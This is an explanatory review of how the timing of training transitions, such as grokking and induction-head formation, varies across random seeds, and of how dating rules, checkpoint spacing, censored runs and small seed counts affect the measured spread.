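# How Much the Timing of Training Transitions Varies Across Random Seeds

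## What is a training transition, and how is the spread of its timing measured?

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. An algorithm called the optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a training step, and an epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Runs last from a few hundred steps to several hundred thousand, and researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way so that they can later test what the network could do at each point. They also keep some examples out of training. Accuracy on these held-out or test examples shows whether the network has learned a rule that works on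 new cases or has only memorised the training examples.

A training transition is a rapid change in what a network can do or in how it computes, after a period of little visible change. For example, a test score can stay at chance level for most of a run and then climb to nearly perfect within a small part of it. Individual abilities can appear abruptly even though the loss often falls fairly smoothly. Most of the evidence on timing concerns two such transitions.

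Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022, occurs when a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In a typical case, from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 97 (to find the remainder when their sum is divided by 97), using a fifth of the 9,409 possible pairs. The network got every training sum right by step 1,000, but its test accuracy stayed near 20% for thousands more steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000.

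The other transition is the formation of induction heads in language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention heads are components of these models that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If the text contained "A B" earlier and has now reached "A" again, the head finds the earlier "A" and makes the model more likely to predict "B". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) detects these heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measuring how strongly each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed it in the first. The resulting prefix-matching score is close to zero early in training and then rises sharply.

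Each run also starts from random weights (the initialisation), and the network usually receives the examples in a shuffled sequence (the data order). A starting number, the seed, determines both. Changing it leaves everything the researcher chose deliberately, such as the architecture, the data, and the size of each update, the same. Repeating a run with different seeds therefore shows how far the transition moves when only the seed changes. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a very small language model on addition modulo 10 with ten seeds and an otherwise identical setup. Test accuracy began to rise sharply anywhere from about epoch 320 to about epoch 760.

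A seed controls different things in different experiments. In the language-model runs in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a new seed changes the initialisation and the batches, including which documents share a sequence. Ootani started every run from the same published weights, so the seeds changed only the split into training and test examples and the data order. Manir and Rupa kept one fixed split and used the whole training set at every step, so there was no data order to vary and the seeds changed only the initialisation. The spreads measured in these three ways are therefore different quantities, even if the transitions are dated by the same method.

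### Dating a transition

A learning curve is a series of scores, so researchers need a rule for choosing which point counts as the transition time. Aoyama and colleagues list the rules in use for language models. The simplest is to take the first checkpoint at which the score passes a threshold, as nearly all work on grokking also does. Another is to take the point where the curve is steepest. Aoyama and colleagues themselves fit three joined straight lines to the curve (flat start, climb, plateau) and take the first knot, where the flat start meets the climb.

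An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In run A, test accuracy stays at 10% until step 4,000, rises linearly to 90% at step 6,000, and then rises by 2.5 percentage points per thousand steps until it reaches 100%. Run B is identical up to step 6,000, but its accuracy then rises half as fast.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First knot | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
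| Steepest slope (middle of the steep stretch) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| First crossing of 95% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| First crossing of 99% | 9,600 | 13,200 | 3,600 |

The rules give dates for run A's transition that differ by thousands of steps, which is inconvenient but harmless if everybody states which rule they used. The last column matters more. The spread between the two runs is zero by the knot or the steepest slope, but 3,600 steps by the 99% threshold. Both results are valid because the knot marks the start of the change and a high threshold marks its completion, and seeds can differ in one without differing in the other.

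The choice of accuracy threshold can change the shape of the measured distribution. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) dated the same 29 runs of a two-layer transformer (the standard language-model architecture) by two thresholds. At 95%, every run crossed between steps 2,040 and 4,240. At 99%, 20 runs crossed between steps 2,340 and 4,760, and the other nine between 5,700 and 46,880. Seen alone, the 99% times look bimodal, with two separate clusters that would suggest two kinds of grokking. Truong and colleagues traced the late cluster to a change in the overall size of the weights, which dropped too far after the 95% crossing and then slowly grew back. Meanwhile, accuracy in those nine runs stayed mostly between 95% and 98%. They call the two clusters an artefact of the threshold rule. That seems right for the onset of grokking, though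 a user who needs 99% accuracy would still face the longer wait in nine of the 29 runs.

First-crossing rules are unreliable when accuracy hovers near the threshold. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, kept training after accuracy first passed 95%. In one standard two-layer setup, 22 of 25 runs fell back to 95% or below at some later check, although 23 were above it at the end. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) therefore counts a transition only when accuracy stays above 98% for three checks in a row. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, had a related problem, because test accuracy in some runs stayed above 98% for many epochs before catching up with training accuracy. They therefore used a test threshold of 98% instead of 99% when measuring the delay between fitting and generalising.

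The measured timing of a transition depends on the choice of score as well as the choice of rule. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked how often the model's top prediction correctly completed a repeated sequence, and in the run they plot, this accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. This is because accuracy counts only the top prediction, so a correct token that climbs from last place among 50,257 candidates to second does not raise it, even though the model has changed.

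### What the checkpoints can resolve

The spacing of saved checkpoints limits how precisely any rule can time a transition. Pythia is a family of openly available language models, which van der Wal and colleagues extended to ten seeds at each of five sizes. Each run has checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. If one run crosses a threshold at step 1,001 and another at step 1,999, both first show the ability at checkpoint 2,000, so the difference of nearly 1,000 steps is lost. Two runs that cross at steps 999 and 1,001 appear to be 1,000 steps apart.

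Van der Wal and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that induction heads form at about 2.5 billion tokens of training. Pythia models train on slightly over two million tokens per step, which puts the transition near step 1,200, where the gap between checkpoints is almost as long as the time being measured. OLMo, another open family, is even less suitable because its first checkpoint after the start comes at step 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the model has by then trained on four billion tokens and has probably made the transition already.

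If true transition times are spread evenly across a gap of width Δ between checkpoints, recording each one at the end of the gap adds a rounding error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean, defined below) of Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. On Pythia's grid, that is roughly 290 steps. Taking the first checkpoint past a threshold will not reveal a seed effect much smaller than this.

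Infrequent checks can also make a spread look like zero. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained ten setups with five seeds each, and in one setup all five runs were recorded as grokking at step 300. The averages in Kataria's table are consistent with a check every 100 steps, so the five runs could have differed by almost 100 steps, a third of the recorded time, and still been recorded at the same step. The example from Manir and Rupa shows the same loss of precision on a larger scale. The run that passed 99% at step 33,000 seems to reappear in their table of seeds with a time of 34,000, and every time in that table is a multiple of 2,000.

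### Putting a number on the spread

Given transition times T₁ to Tₙ from n seeds, with mean T̄, the sample standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² / (n − 1) ].

The standard deviation s is measured in the same unit as the transition times, which makes setups hard to compare. A standard deviation of 400 steps is large for a transition at step 1,000 but negligible for one at step 100,000. Dividing s by the mean time T̄ gives the coefficient of variation, CV = s/T̄. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), nine runs of one setup first crossed 99% test accuracy at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps, so the CV is 361/3,398, or about 11%.

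A single late run can badly distort the coefficient of variation (CV). Four of Manir and Rupa's five seeds for a two-layer network grokked, with delays between fitting and generalising of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps. The mean is 72,000 and the sample standard deviation is about 92,000 (the paper reports 85,536, which does not match the four delays), so the CV is 128%. Without the 210,000-step run, the mean is 26,000, the standard deviation is 6,000 and the CV is 23%, but neither CV describes the four runs well.

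A logarithmic scale often suits such data better because transition times cannot fall below zero but can run very late, and because seeds tend to differ by a factor more than by a fixed number of steps. The standard deviation is computed as before, but on the base-10 logarithm of each time. Raising 10 to that power gives a typical factor, so a standard deviation of 0.03 means a factor of 10^0.03 ≈ 1.07, or a spread of about 7%. When the standard deviation is small, multiplying it by 2.3 gives nearly the same answer as the CV. Manir and Rupa's four delays have a standard deviation of 0.47 on this scale, a factor of 2.9. The late run still dominates this figure, but less than it does on the original scale.

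Aoyama and colleagues report their seed variation in these units. In one setup, with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the mean over three seeds is 3.507 and the standard deviation is 0.029, or about 3,200 steps, give or take 7%. Checkpoints at that stage of training are ten million tokens apart, which is about 600 steps, or nearly a fifth of the transition time. The measured spread can be smaller than this gap because the fitted lines can place a knot between two checkpoints. The precision therefore depends partly on the fit, and the true shape of the curve between checkpoints is unknown.

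### Runs that end before the transition

A run is censored if it reaches the end of its training budget without making a transition. Its transition time is either longer than the budget or infinite, and the data cannot distinguish the two. Many papers on grokking leave censored runs out of their averages. Song and Ye exclude them, as do Manir and Rupa, though Manir and Rupa list the failures beside the mean. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) includes only runs that grokked in its statistical tests on timing.

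Leaving them out biases the mean downwards, because the missing runs are exactly the slow ones. Hampton and colleagues give the figures for both treatments. Of 25 runs of their standard one-layer setup, eight crossed 95% within the budget of 50,000 epochs, and those eight did so at epoch 37,350 on average. Counting each of the other 17 runs as 50,000 gives

(8 × 37,350 + 17 × 50,000) / 25 = 45,952.

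Statisticians call this the restricted mean. It is still too low as an estimate of the average transition time, since the 17 runs would have needed more than 50,000 epochs, but it accurately summarizes what happened up to that limit. The mean of the successes alone could never have exceeded 50,000, whatever the true average was. The standard deviation of Hampton and colleagues' eight successes, 7,873 epochs, also describes only the fast end of the distribution, because nobody has observed the slow end.

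The bias from leaving out failed runs can even reverse a comparison. Manir and Rupa's two-layer network grokked in four of five runs, with a mean delay of 72,000 steps, and an eight-layer variant grokked in three of five, with a mean of 33,333. By these means, the deeper network is twice as fast. But ranking all five runs of each network by delay, with the failures last, gives a median of 32,000 steps for the two-layer network and 48,000 for the eight-layer one. Five seeds are too few to settle which network is faster, but the example shows why failed runs must be included.

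A survival curve includes censored runs, which ended before making the transition. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Here the curve S(t) is the fraction of runs that have not yet made the transition at step t. It starts at 1 and drops each time a run makes the transition. For Hampton and colleagues' 25 runs, it ends at 17/25, or 0.68, at epoch 50,000 and does not extend beyond the observed data. The restricted mean is the area under the curve up to that point, and the median is the step at which the curve reaches one half, if it does. When runs stop at different times, the standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. If n runs are still being observed and have not yet made the transition, the next transition lowers the curve by 1/n of its current height. A censored run is therefore counted in n until its observation ends.

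Models that predict transition times can also include censored runs. Kataria completed 356 runs, of which 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Kataria's main formula, which predicts grokking time from settings such as the amount of data, uses only those 297. Kataria then fitted a survival model to all 356 and found that each setting still affected the time in the same direction. The number of censored runs depends on the dating rule, since a stricter threshold counts fewer runs as grokked (301 at a threshold of 85% and 287 at 99%).

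*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) selects runs more strictly. For one task, 1,000 seeds yielded 177 runs with a final test accuracy of at least 95%. Only 105 met all the criteria for clean grokking, and the main analysis uses the first 30 of those. That is reasonable for a study of how grokking works, but a spread computed from those 30 runs would describe only runs that grok cleanly and would be little help in predicting the outcome of a new seed.

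### How many seeds it takes

Three seeds per setup is common, five is respectable and ten is unusual, because each one costs a full training run. A mean can get by on so few, but a standard deviation cannot. If transition times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), statistics textbooks give an exact confidence interval for the true standard deviation. In the notation of SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, it runs

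from s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅],

where s is the sample value and the two χ² terms are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Putting in numbers gives the following multiples of s for a 95% interval.

| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 1.28 |

With three seeds, the true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. For example, Aoyama and colleagues' 7% comes from three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.029 in the logarithms of the times. If those logarithms are normally distributed, the true spread could be anywhere from about 3.5% to about 50%. The nine grokking runs with a CV of 11% give a narrower range, roughly 7% to 20%. Even 40 seeds leave an uncertainty of about a quarter either way, so showing that one setup is 20% more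 variable than another would take far more runs than researchers usually do.

Pooling several setups can make the estimate of spread more precise. Aoyama and colleagues ran six setups with three seeds each. If all six have the same relative spread, the pooled estimate is as precise as one from 13 seeds of a single setup, with confidence limits of about 0.72 and 1.65 times the estimate. Three seeds per setup are too few to test this assumption well.

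The table also assumes that transition times form a single bell-shaped cluster, but grokking times do not always do so. In Truong and colleagues' 29 runs, dated at 99%, nine belonged to the late cluster. Three seeds picked at random from that setup would all have come from the early cluster about a third of the time, and their modest standard deviation would not have shown that a run could take ten times as long. Rarer late runs are even easier to miss. If one run in ten is very late, the chance of seeing no such run is 73% with three seeds, 35% with ten, and about 1.5% with 40.

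## How much does the time of grokking vary between seeds?

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the phenomenon in networks trained on small tables of arithmetic. They found that networks needed more optimisation to generalise when the training set was smaller. The delay could last hundreds of thousands of steps, according to Manir and Rupa. A single learning curve doesn't show how long another seed would take, and Ootani complains that researchers still report grokking from individual runs.

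Several papers from 2026 repeat the same setup with five or ten seeds. The spread in grokking time ranges from a few per cent to more than a factor of ten, and in some setups, some runs never grok.

### The measured spreads

Grokking times vary least between seeds in the experiments by Kataria, who trained plain feed-forward networks (without attention) to add modulo 113 or divide modulo 97. Kataria repeated ten setups, ranging from quick to slow to grok, with five initialisations each, and defined the grokking time as the step at which test accuracy first passed 95%. The median coefficient of variation (CV) across these setups is 8%. For a setup that groks at step 10,000 on average, that is a standard deviation of 800 steps. If the times are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of seeds would grok between steps 9,200 and 10,800.

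Kataria puts the largest CV at 18% and attributes it to a setup close to the boundary beyond which networks stop grokking. But the paper's table of seeds omits that setup and lists another with a CV of 68%, a network trained on 97% of the division table. Four of its five runs grokked, at step 350 on average, with a standard deviation of 238 steps. The small mean inflates the CV. A slower setup in the same table has a standard deviation of 1,503 steps but a CV of only 13.6%. It is harder to explain why the fifth run didn't grok in 150,000 steps when the other four grokked in under 1,000.

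In Manir and Rupa's experiments on addition modulo 97, the grokking delay varied much more between seeds for a one-layer transformer than for a four-layer feed-forward network. Both networks grokked with all five seeds. The feed-forward network's delays ranged from 40,000 to 54,000 steps, with a CV of 12%, in line with Kataria's results. The transformer's delays were 30,000, 32,000, 42,000, 74,000 and 76,000 steps, a CV of 44%. The average delays were similar (45,600 steps for the feed-forward network and 50,800 for the transformer), so the difference in spread does not come from one network taking longer to grok.

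The difference remained when Manir and Rupa repeated the comparison after tuning each network's weight decay, a setting that makes the optimiser shrink every weight slightly at each step. The CVs were then 24% for the feed-forward network and 76% for the transformer. On multiplication, they were 13% and 50%. Each of these figures is uncertain because it is based on five seeds, but the transformer's CV was more than three times the feed-forward network's in all three comparisons.

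The difference in variation between the transformer and the feed-forward network may not be due to their architectures, because the two networks also used different optimisers. The feed-forward network's delay also varied more between seeds when Manir and Rupa changed its activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. With GELU, the CV on addition was the 12% given above. With ReLU, another common choice, all five seeds still grokked, but the mean delay rose to 196,800 steps and the CV to 46%. Their two-layer network varied even more, with the CV of 128% worked out in the previous section, and one of its seeds had not grokked by step 400,000.

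Ootani's very small language model, with about 12,000 weights, falls in the middle of this range. The ten transitions mentioned earlier, between about epochs 320 and 760, came at a weight decay of 0.1. The model trained on 80 sums in batches of 16, so each epoch was five steps and the transitions came after roughly 1,600 to 3,800 steps. Ootani gives no standard deviation, but ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation of around 140 epochs and a CV of about a quarter.

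At other values of weight decay, most of Ootani's runs have no transition time because they never grokked. Ootani counts a run as grokked if its best test accuracy reaches 70%, which happened in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. A decay of 1.0 stopped the model from learning anything, and its best test accuracy averaged 2%, below the 10% that guessing would give.

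These rates come with some loose ends. Ootani describes ten seeds per setting, but ten runs cannot produce a rate of 27%, so that figure must come from a larger sample. A figure caption also has all ten seeds grokking at a decay of 0.1, where the table has 90%. Ootani's larger samples are more reliable and agree with the general picture: 86 of 100 seeds grokked at a decay of 0.1, and 74 of 300 at 0.01. (A change that affected only how the processor rounded its sums made that 81 of 300, with some seeds switching in each direction.)

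*Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* (Song and Ye, 2026) has by far the largest collection of seeds. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division, with ten seeds for each of 1,736 combinations of modulus and network width. Each seed also changed which half of the division table the network trained on. They measured the delay in epochs from 99% training accuracy to 98% test accuracy. Of the 17,360 runs, 13,407 had a delay and 370 ended before the delay could be determined. In the other 3,583, the delay was zero because the network had generalised by the time it fitted its training data.

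Whether there is a delay can depend on the seed alone. At modulus 149 and width 96, six seeds had a delay and four did not. At modulus 197 and width 316, two seeds had no delay, seven had a delay of one epoch and one had a delay of two. The CV of those ten delays is 63%, higher than the 44% of Manir and Rupa's transformer, but it means little because the average delay is close to zero. The slowest and fastest seeds differ by only two epochs, or about 76 updates. The spread mattered more at other combinations of modulus and width. At modulus 149 and width 1,000, for example, the average delay over five seeds was 36.4 epochs even though at least one seed had none, so the other four must have averaged at least 45.

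Song and Ye's main results use only the smallest delay among the seeds, because they want to know at what size every seed starts to grok. These results therefore don't show how much the delay varies between seeds, and they depend on how many seeds are run. When Song and Ye used five seeds instead of ten, 76 of the 1,736 combinations changed category.

The table lists the main results. For Manir and Rupa and for Song and Ye, the CVs are for the delay, not the grokking time. The two are nearly the same in Manir and Rupa's runs, because those runs fitted their training data within 4,000 steps.

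| Study and setup | Seeds | Dating rule | Runs that grokked | Range | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria: modular addition and division, ten feed-forward setups | 5 each | Test accuracy first passes 95% | 4 of 5 in the setup with a CV of 68% | Setup averages from 300 to 13,120 steps | Median 8%; stated maximum 18%, but one listed setup has 68% |
| Manir and Rupa: addition, four-layer feed-forward network | 5 | 99% training to 99% test accuracy | 5 | 40,000–54,000 steps | 12% |
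| Manir and Rupa: addition, one-layer transformer | 5 | Same | 5 | 30,000–76,000 steps | 44% |
| Manir and Rupa: addition, two-layer feed-forward network | 5 | Same | 4 | 20,000–210,000 steps | 128% |
| Manir and Rupa: multiplication, four-layer feed-forward network | 5 | Same | 5 | 22,000–30,000 steps | 13% |
| Manir and Rupa: multiplication, one-layer transformer | 5 | Same | 5 | 20,000–64,000 steps | 50% |
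| Ootani: addition modulo 10, weight decay 0.1 | 10 | Sharp rise in the plotted test accuracy | 9 or 10 | Epochs 320–760 | About 26%, estimated from the range |
| Song and Ye: division modulo 197, width 316 | 10 | 99% training to 98% test accuracy | 8 with a delay, 2 without | 0–2 epochs | 63% |

### Initialisation's share of the variance

Kataria also states that initialisation accounts for roughly 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time. This sounds as if the seed hardly matters, but the figure is a share of a total:

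share = V_seed / (V_seed + V_setup),

where V_seed is the variance between seeds of the same setup and V_setup is the variance between setups. The share can be small because seeds differ little or because the setups differ enormously.

Kataria's ten repeated setups average between 300 and 13,120 steps. The natural logarithms of those averages have a standard deviation of about 1.4, or a variance of about 2. On the same scale, a seed spread of 8% is a standard deviation of 0.08 and a variance of 0.0064, about 0.3% of the total. A spread of 18% would account for about 1.6%. Kataria's figure is therefore plausible for a sweep that contains some less stable setups.

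The seeds' share of the total variance is a poor guide to how uncertain the timing of a single run is. In Manir and Rupa's transformer, the slowest of five seeds took two and a half times as long as the fastest, and the delays have a variance of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. By the same calculation, that would be only about 10% of the total variance in a sweep as varied as Kataria's ten setups. Adding more extreme setups would lower the share further, and keeping only one would raise it to 100%, but neither change would make the timing of any run more or less certain.

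Someone who has already chosen a setup and wants to know when the next run will grok therefore needs that setup's own CV. The share shows whether settings or seeds explain more of the differences across a whole sweep. A formula can fit the effect of a setting closely and still predict individual runs poorly. For example, the delay law in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) fits the effect of weight decay with an R² of 0.97, but has an average error of 34.6% when it predicts the delays of 60 seeds.

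### Do grokking times vary widely?

The common description of grokking times as varying widely between seeds (Ootani calls this a "seed lottery") fits some of these setups much better than others. With a CV of 8%, the slowest of five seeds typically takes about 1.2 times as long as the fastest. The ratio is about 1.4 for Manir and Rupa's four-layer network, 2.4 for Ootani's model, 2.5 for the transformer on addition and more than ten for the two-layer network. Some of the difference between these setups is real, and some comes from how the researchers ran and scored their experiments.

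Kataria's text suggests that grokking times vary more across seeds near the settings where grokking fails, and the two-layer network fits this idea. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network of the same width with the same settings, and none of its five seeds grokked. They also trained on only 20% of the possible pairs, less than in any of Kataria's setups, and Power and colleagues found that generalisation was slowest with small training sets.

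Manir and Rupa's experiments with weight decay give less support to the idea that relative spread grows near the boundary where grokking fails. They trained a wider four-layer network at several weight decays, with three seeds each. As they lowered the decay from 0.001 to 0.0005 and then to 0.0001, the mean delay rose from 25,333 steps to 45,333 and then 220,000. The standard deviation rose about sevenfold, but the CV stayed almost flat, at 20%, 17% and 16%. At 0.00005, only one of the three seeds grokked. The measured CV therefore did not rise before seeds began to fail, although with three seeds even a doubling of the true CV could have gone unnoticed. The transformer's CV moved between 28% and 70% with no steady trend. It was highest at the lowest decay that still produced grokking, which is weak evidence for the boundary idea.

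The failed runs at a decay of 0.00005 may have ended too early. The one successful seed had a delay of 388,000 steps, and training stopped at step 400,000. If halving the decay roughly doubles the delay, the 220,000-step delay at 0.0001 would become about 440,000 steps, and most runs would miss the limit. The boundary would then depend partly on when Manir and Rupa stopped training. The same may be true of Ootani's runs at a decay of 0.01, which had at most 1,500 epochs.

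A short budget also makes the spread among successful runs look smaller, because it removes the slow ones. Kataria's limit of 150,000 steps would have cut off the late run that dominates the CV of Manir and Rupa's two-layer network. Stopping Manir and Rupa's transformer on addition at step 60,000 would have left three successes with a CV of 19% instead of five with 44%. This does not seem to explain Kataria's low CVs, because even the slowest of the ten setups grokked at step 13,120 on average, less than a tenth of the budget.

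Kataria dated grokking by when test accuracy reached 95%, while Manir and Rupa required 99%. This difference could matter a great deal for the two-layer network. In the run that Manir and Rupa describe in detail, test accuracy levelled off at about 99.35%, which is only 26 more correct answers, out of 7,527 test sums, than the threshold requires. Another seed could generalise just as early but level off slightly lower, and be recorded as a very late run or a failure. First-crossing times alone are not enough to tell whether this happened to the seed that grokked at step 212,000 or the one that never did. It did happen in nine of the 29 transformer runs described in the previous section.

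The threshold also matters because, with a small test set, a few answers can change the grokking rate. Ootani's addition table has 100 entries, so training on 80 leaves 20 for testing. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% requires only two more correct answers, yet it lowers the grokking rate from 90% to 70% at a weight decay of 0.1 and from 27% to 17% at 0.01. The rates at decays of 0 and 1.0 do not change, so weight decay still has the same broad effect.

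Song and Ye's delays depend on how they measure training accuracy. They compute it during each epoch, while dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, but they measure test accuracy after the epoch with dropout off. This makes the network appear to fit its training data later than it does, which shortens the measured delay. When they trained the same kind of network on random labels, measuring training accuracy after each epoch with dropout off gave fitting times two to fourteen times shorter. Some of the 3,583 zero delays might therefore be positive if training accuracy were measured this way.

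The figures for Manir and Rupa's two-layer network understate its spread because they leave out the failed run. The fastest seed grokked at step 22,000 and the failed one had not grokked by step 400,000, so the slowest-to-fastest ratio is at least 18. The CV does not reflect this wider spread. If the failed run is counted as grokking at the end of training, the standard deviation of the delays rises from 92,000 to 166,000 steps, but the mean nearly doubles, so the CV falls slightly, from 128% to 121%. The individual times and the number of failures describe a setup like this better than any single percentage.

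Grokking time most likely varies several times more between seeds in some setups than in others, even when every seed groks well before the training budget runs out. Neither the budget nor excluded runs can explain the contrast between Manir and Rupa's four-layer network and their transformer, because all ten runs on addition grokked, the last at step 80,000 of a possible 600,000. The two networks also had the same training examples and the same 99% threshold, and they took about equally long on average. The threshold could still have affected them differently if the transformer's accuracy tended to hover just below 99%, but the same contrast appeared on multiplication.

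## How much does timing vary in language model pretraining?

The networks in the grokking experiments are small and learn a single task. Language models have millions or billions of weights and first learn from a large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining is expensive, so few researchers repeat a run with several seeds. The first evidence on timing came from comparing models of different sizes.

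### Induction heads across model sizes

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model gains from more text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the larger models and from 1 to 3 billion in a set of small ones. The larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion weights, but all made the transition in the first few per cent of training.

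This is weak evidence about seeds, because all the models that shared a dataset were trained on the same examples in the same order. Olsson and colleagues also saved snapshots of the larger models only when the number of steps doubled, so most of the window falls between the snapshots at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens.

Changing the architecture did move the transition. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer to pass each token information about the token before it. When Olsson and colleagues modified the attention heads to use the previous token directly, two-layer models formed induction heads earlier, and one-layer models, which otherwise never form them, formed them too.

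*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) later measured these previous-token heads across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. At each checkpoint, Trott found the head that attended most to the preceding token, averaged over sentences from ten stories. This maximum attention began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000 at every size, slightly earlier in larger models. The curves of same-sized models had an average correlation of 0.99, although the layer in which the head formed varied much more.

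Seeds can make the transition at steps that differ by more than 1% even when their scores have a correlation of 0.99. Trott used 16 checkpoints, and only a few of them fall in the window where the score rises. Two runs with low scores before the window and high scores after it will correlate strongly even if one rises several hundred steps later than the other.

### A formula for when induction heads form

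Researchers have reported quite different token counts for the formation of induction heads, from 64 million to 3 billion. Aoyama and colleagues traced much of this variation to two settings: the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They dated the transition in 35 models by the first knot in the prefix-matching score, and found that the number of updates needed is about

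U = 570,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, but each update covers twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens rises by about 55%. Induction heads did not form with context sizes of 16 or less.

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, compared with an average of 3,200 for the three seeds described earlier. For Pythia's much larger batches, it gives about 400 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, well before the 2.5 billion that van der Wal and colleagues cite. Some of the difference probably comes from the dating rule, since the knot marks the start of the climb.

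Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. This overstates the formula's precision, because the token count is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size and the context size, and both the prediction and the observation include those two sizes. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of updates.

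Model size had no significant effect on timing (p = 0.97), but the confidence interval is wide. Within it, the largest model (6.9 billion weights) could need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest (50 million).

### The spread across seeds

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their setups with two more seeds each. The table converts their logarithmic results into numbers of updates and percentages. Its last column compares the gap between saved checkpoints with the transition time.

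| Batch size × context size | Average transition (updates) | Standard deviation across seeds | Checkpoint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 48% |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 16% | 36% |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 7% | 19% |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 2% | 11% |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 79% |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 23% |

The setup affects timing far more than the seed does. The slowest setup takes 25 times as many updates as the fastest, while seeds of the same setup typically differ by 2% to 16%. This variation between seeds is similar to that in the more stable grokking experiments, such as Kataria's, with a median of 8%.

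The differences between the six percentages may be due to chance. If the true spread were the same in every setup and the logarithms of the transition times were normally distributed, the largest of the six standard deviations would be at least eight times the smallest in about one experiment in five. Pooling the six setups under these assumptions gives a spread of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 17%.

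The gap between checkpoints is also larger than the measured spread in all six setups, so every percentage depends partly on the fitted lines. The 5% figure for the setup with 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens is the least certain, because the gap there is nearly as long as the time from the start of training to the transition. A spread of around 10% is still the best estimate for induction heads, but more frequent checkpoints could raise or lower it.

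### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues have the largest set of repeated pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. They described every checkpoint by 14 statistics of the model's weights, such as their average size and variance, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five successive states. The table gives the average training step, in thousands, at which each change of state occurred, with the standard deviation across seeds.

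| Model size (weights) | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

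At the four smaller sizes, the seeds agree closely, with a CV of at most 14% for the first change and 3% for the last. The CV of zero for the 160-million-weight models means only that every seed changed state at the same checkpoint. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the actual timing could still differ by less than that.

The 410-million-weight models are much less regular. The averages in the table exclude two of the ten seeds, which had sudden loss spikes and ended with poor scores. Even among the other eight, the standard deviation of the time of the first change is larger than the mean. Times cannot be negative, so at least one of these seeds must have made its first change after step 35,000, long after most of the others. Van der Wal and colleagues do not explain this.

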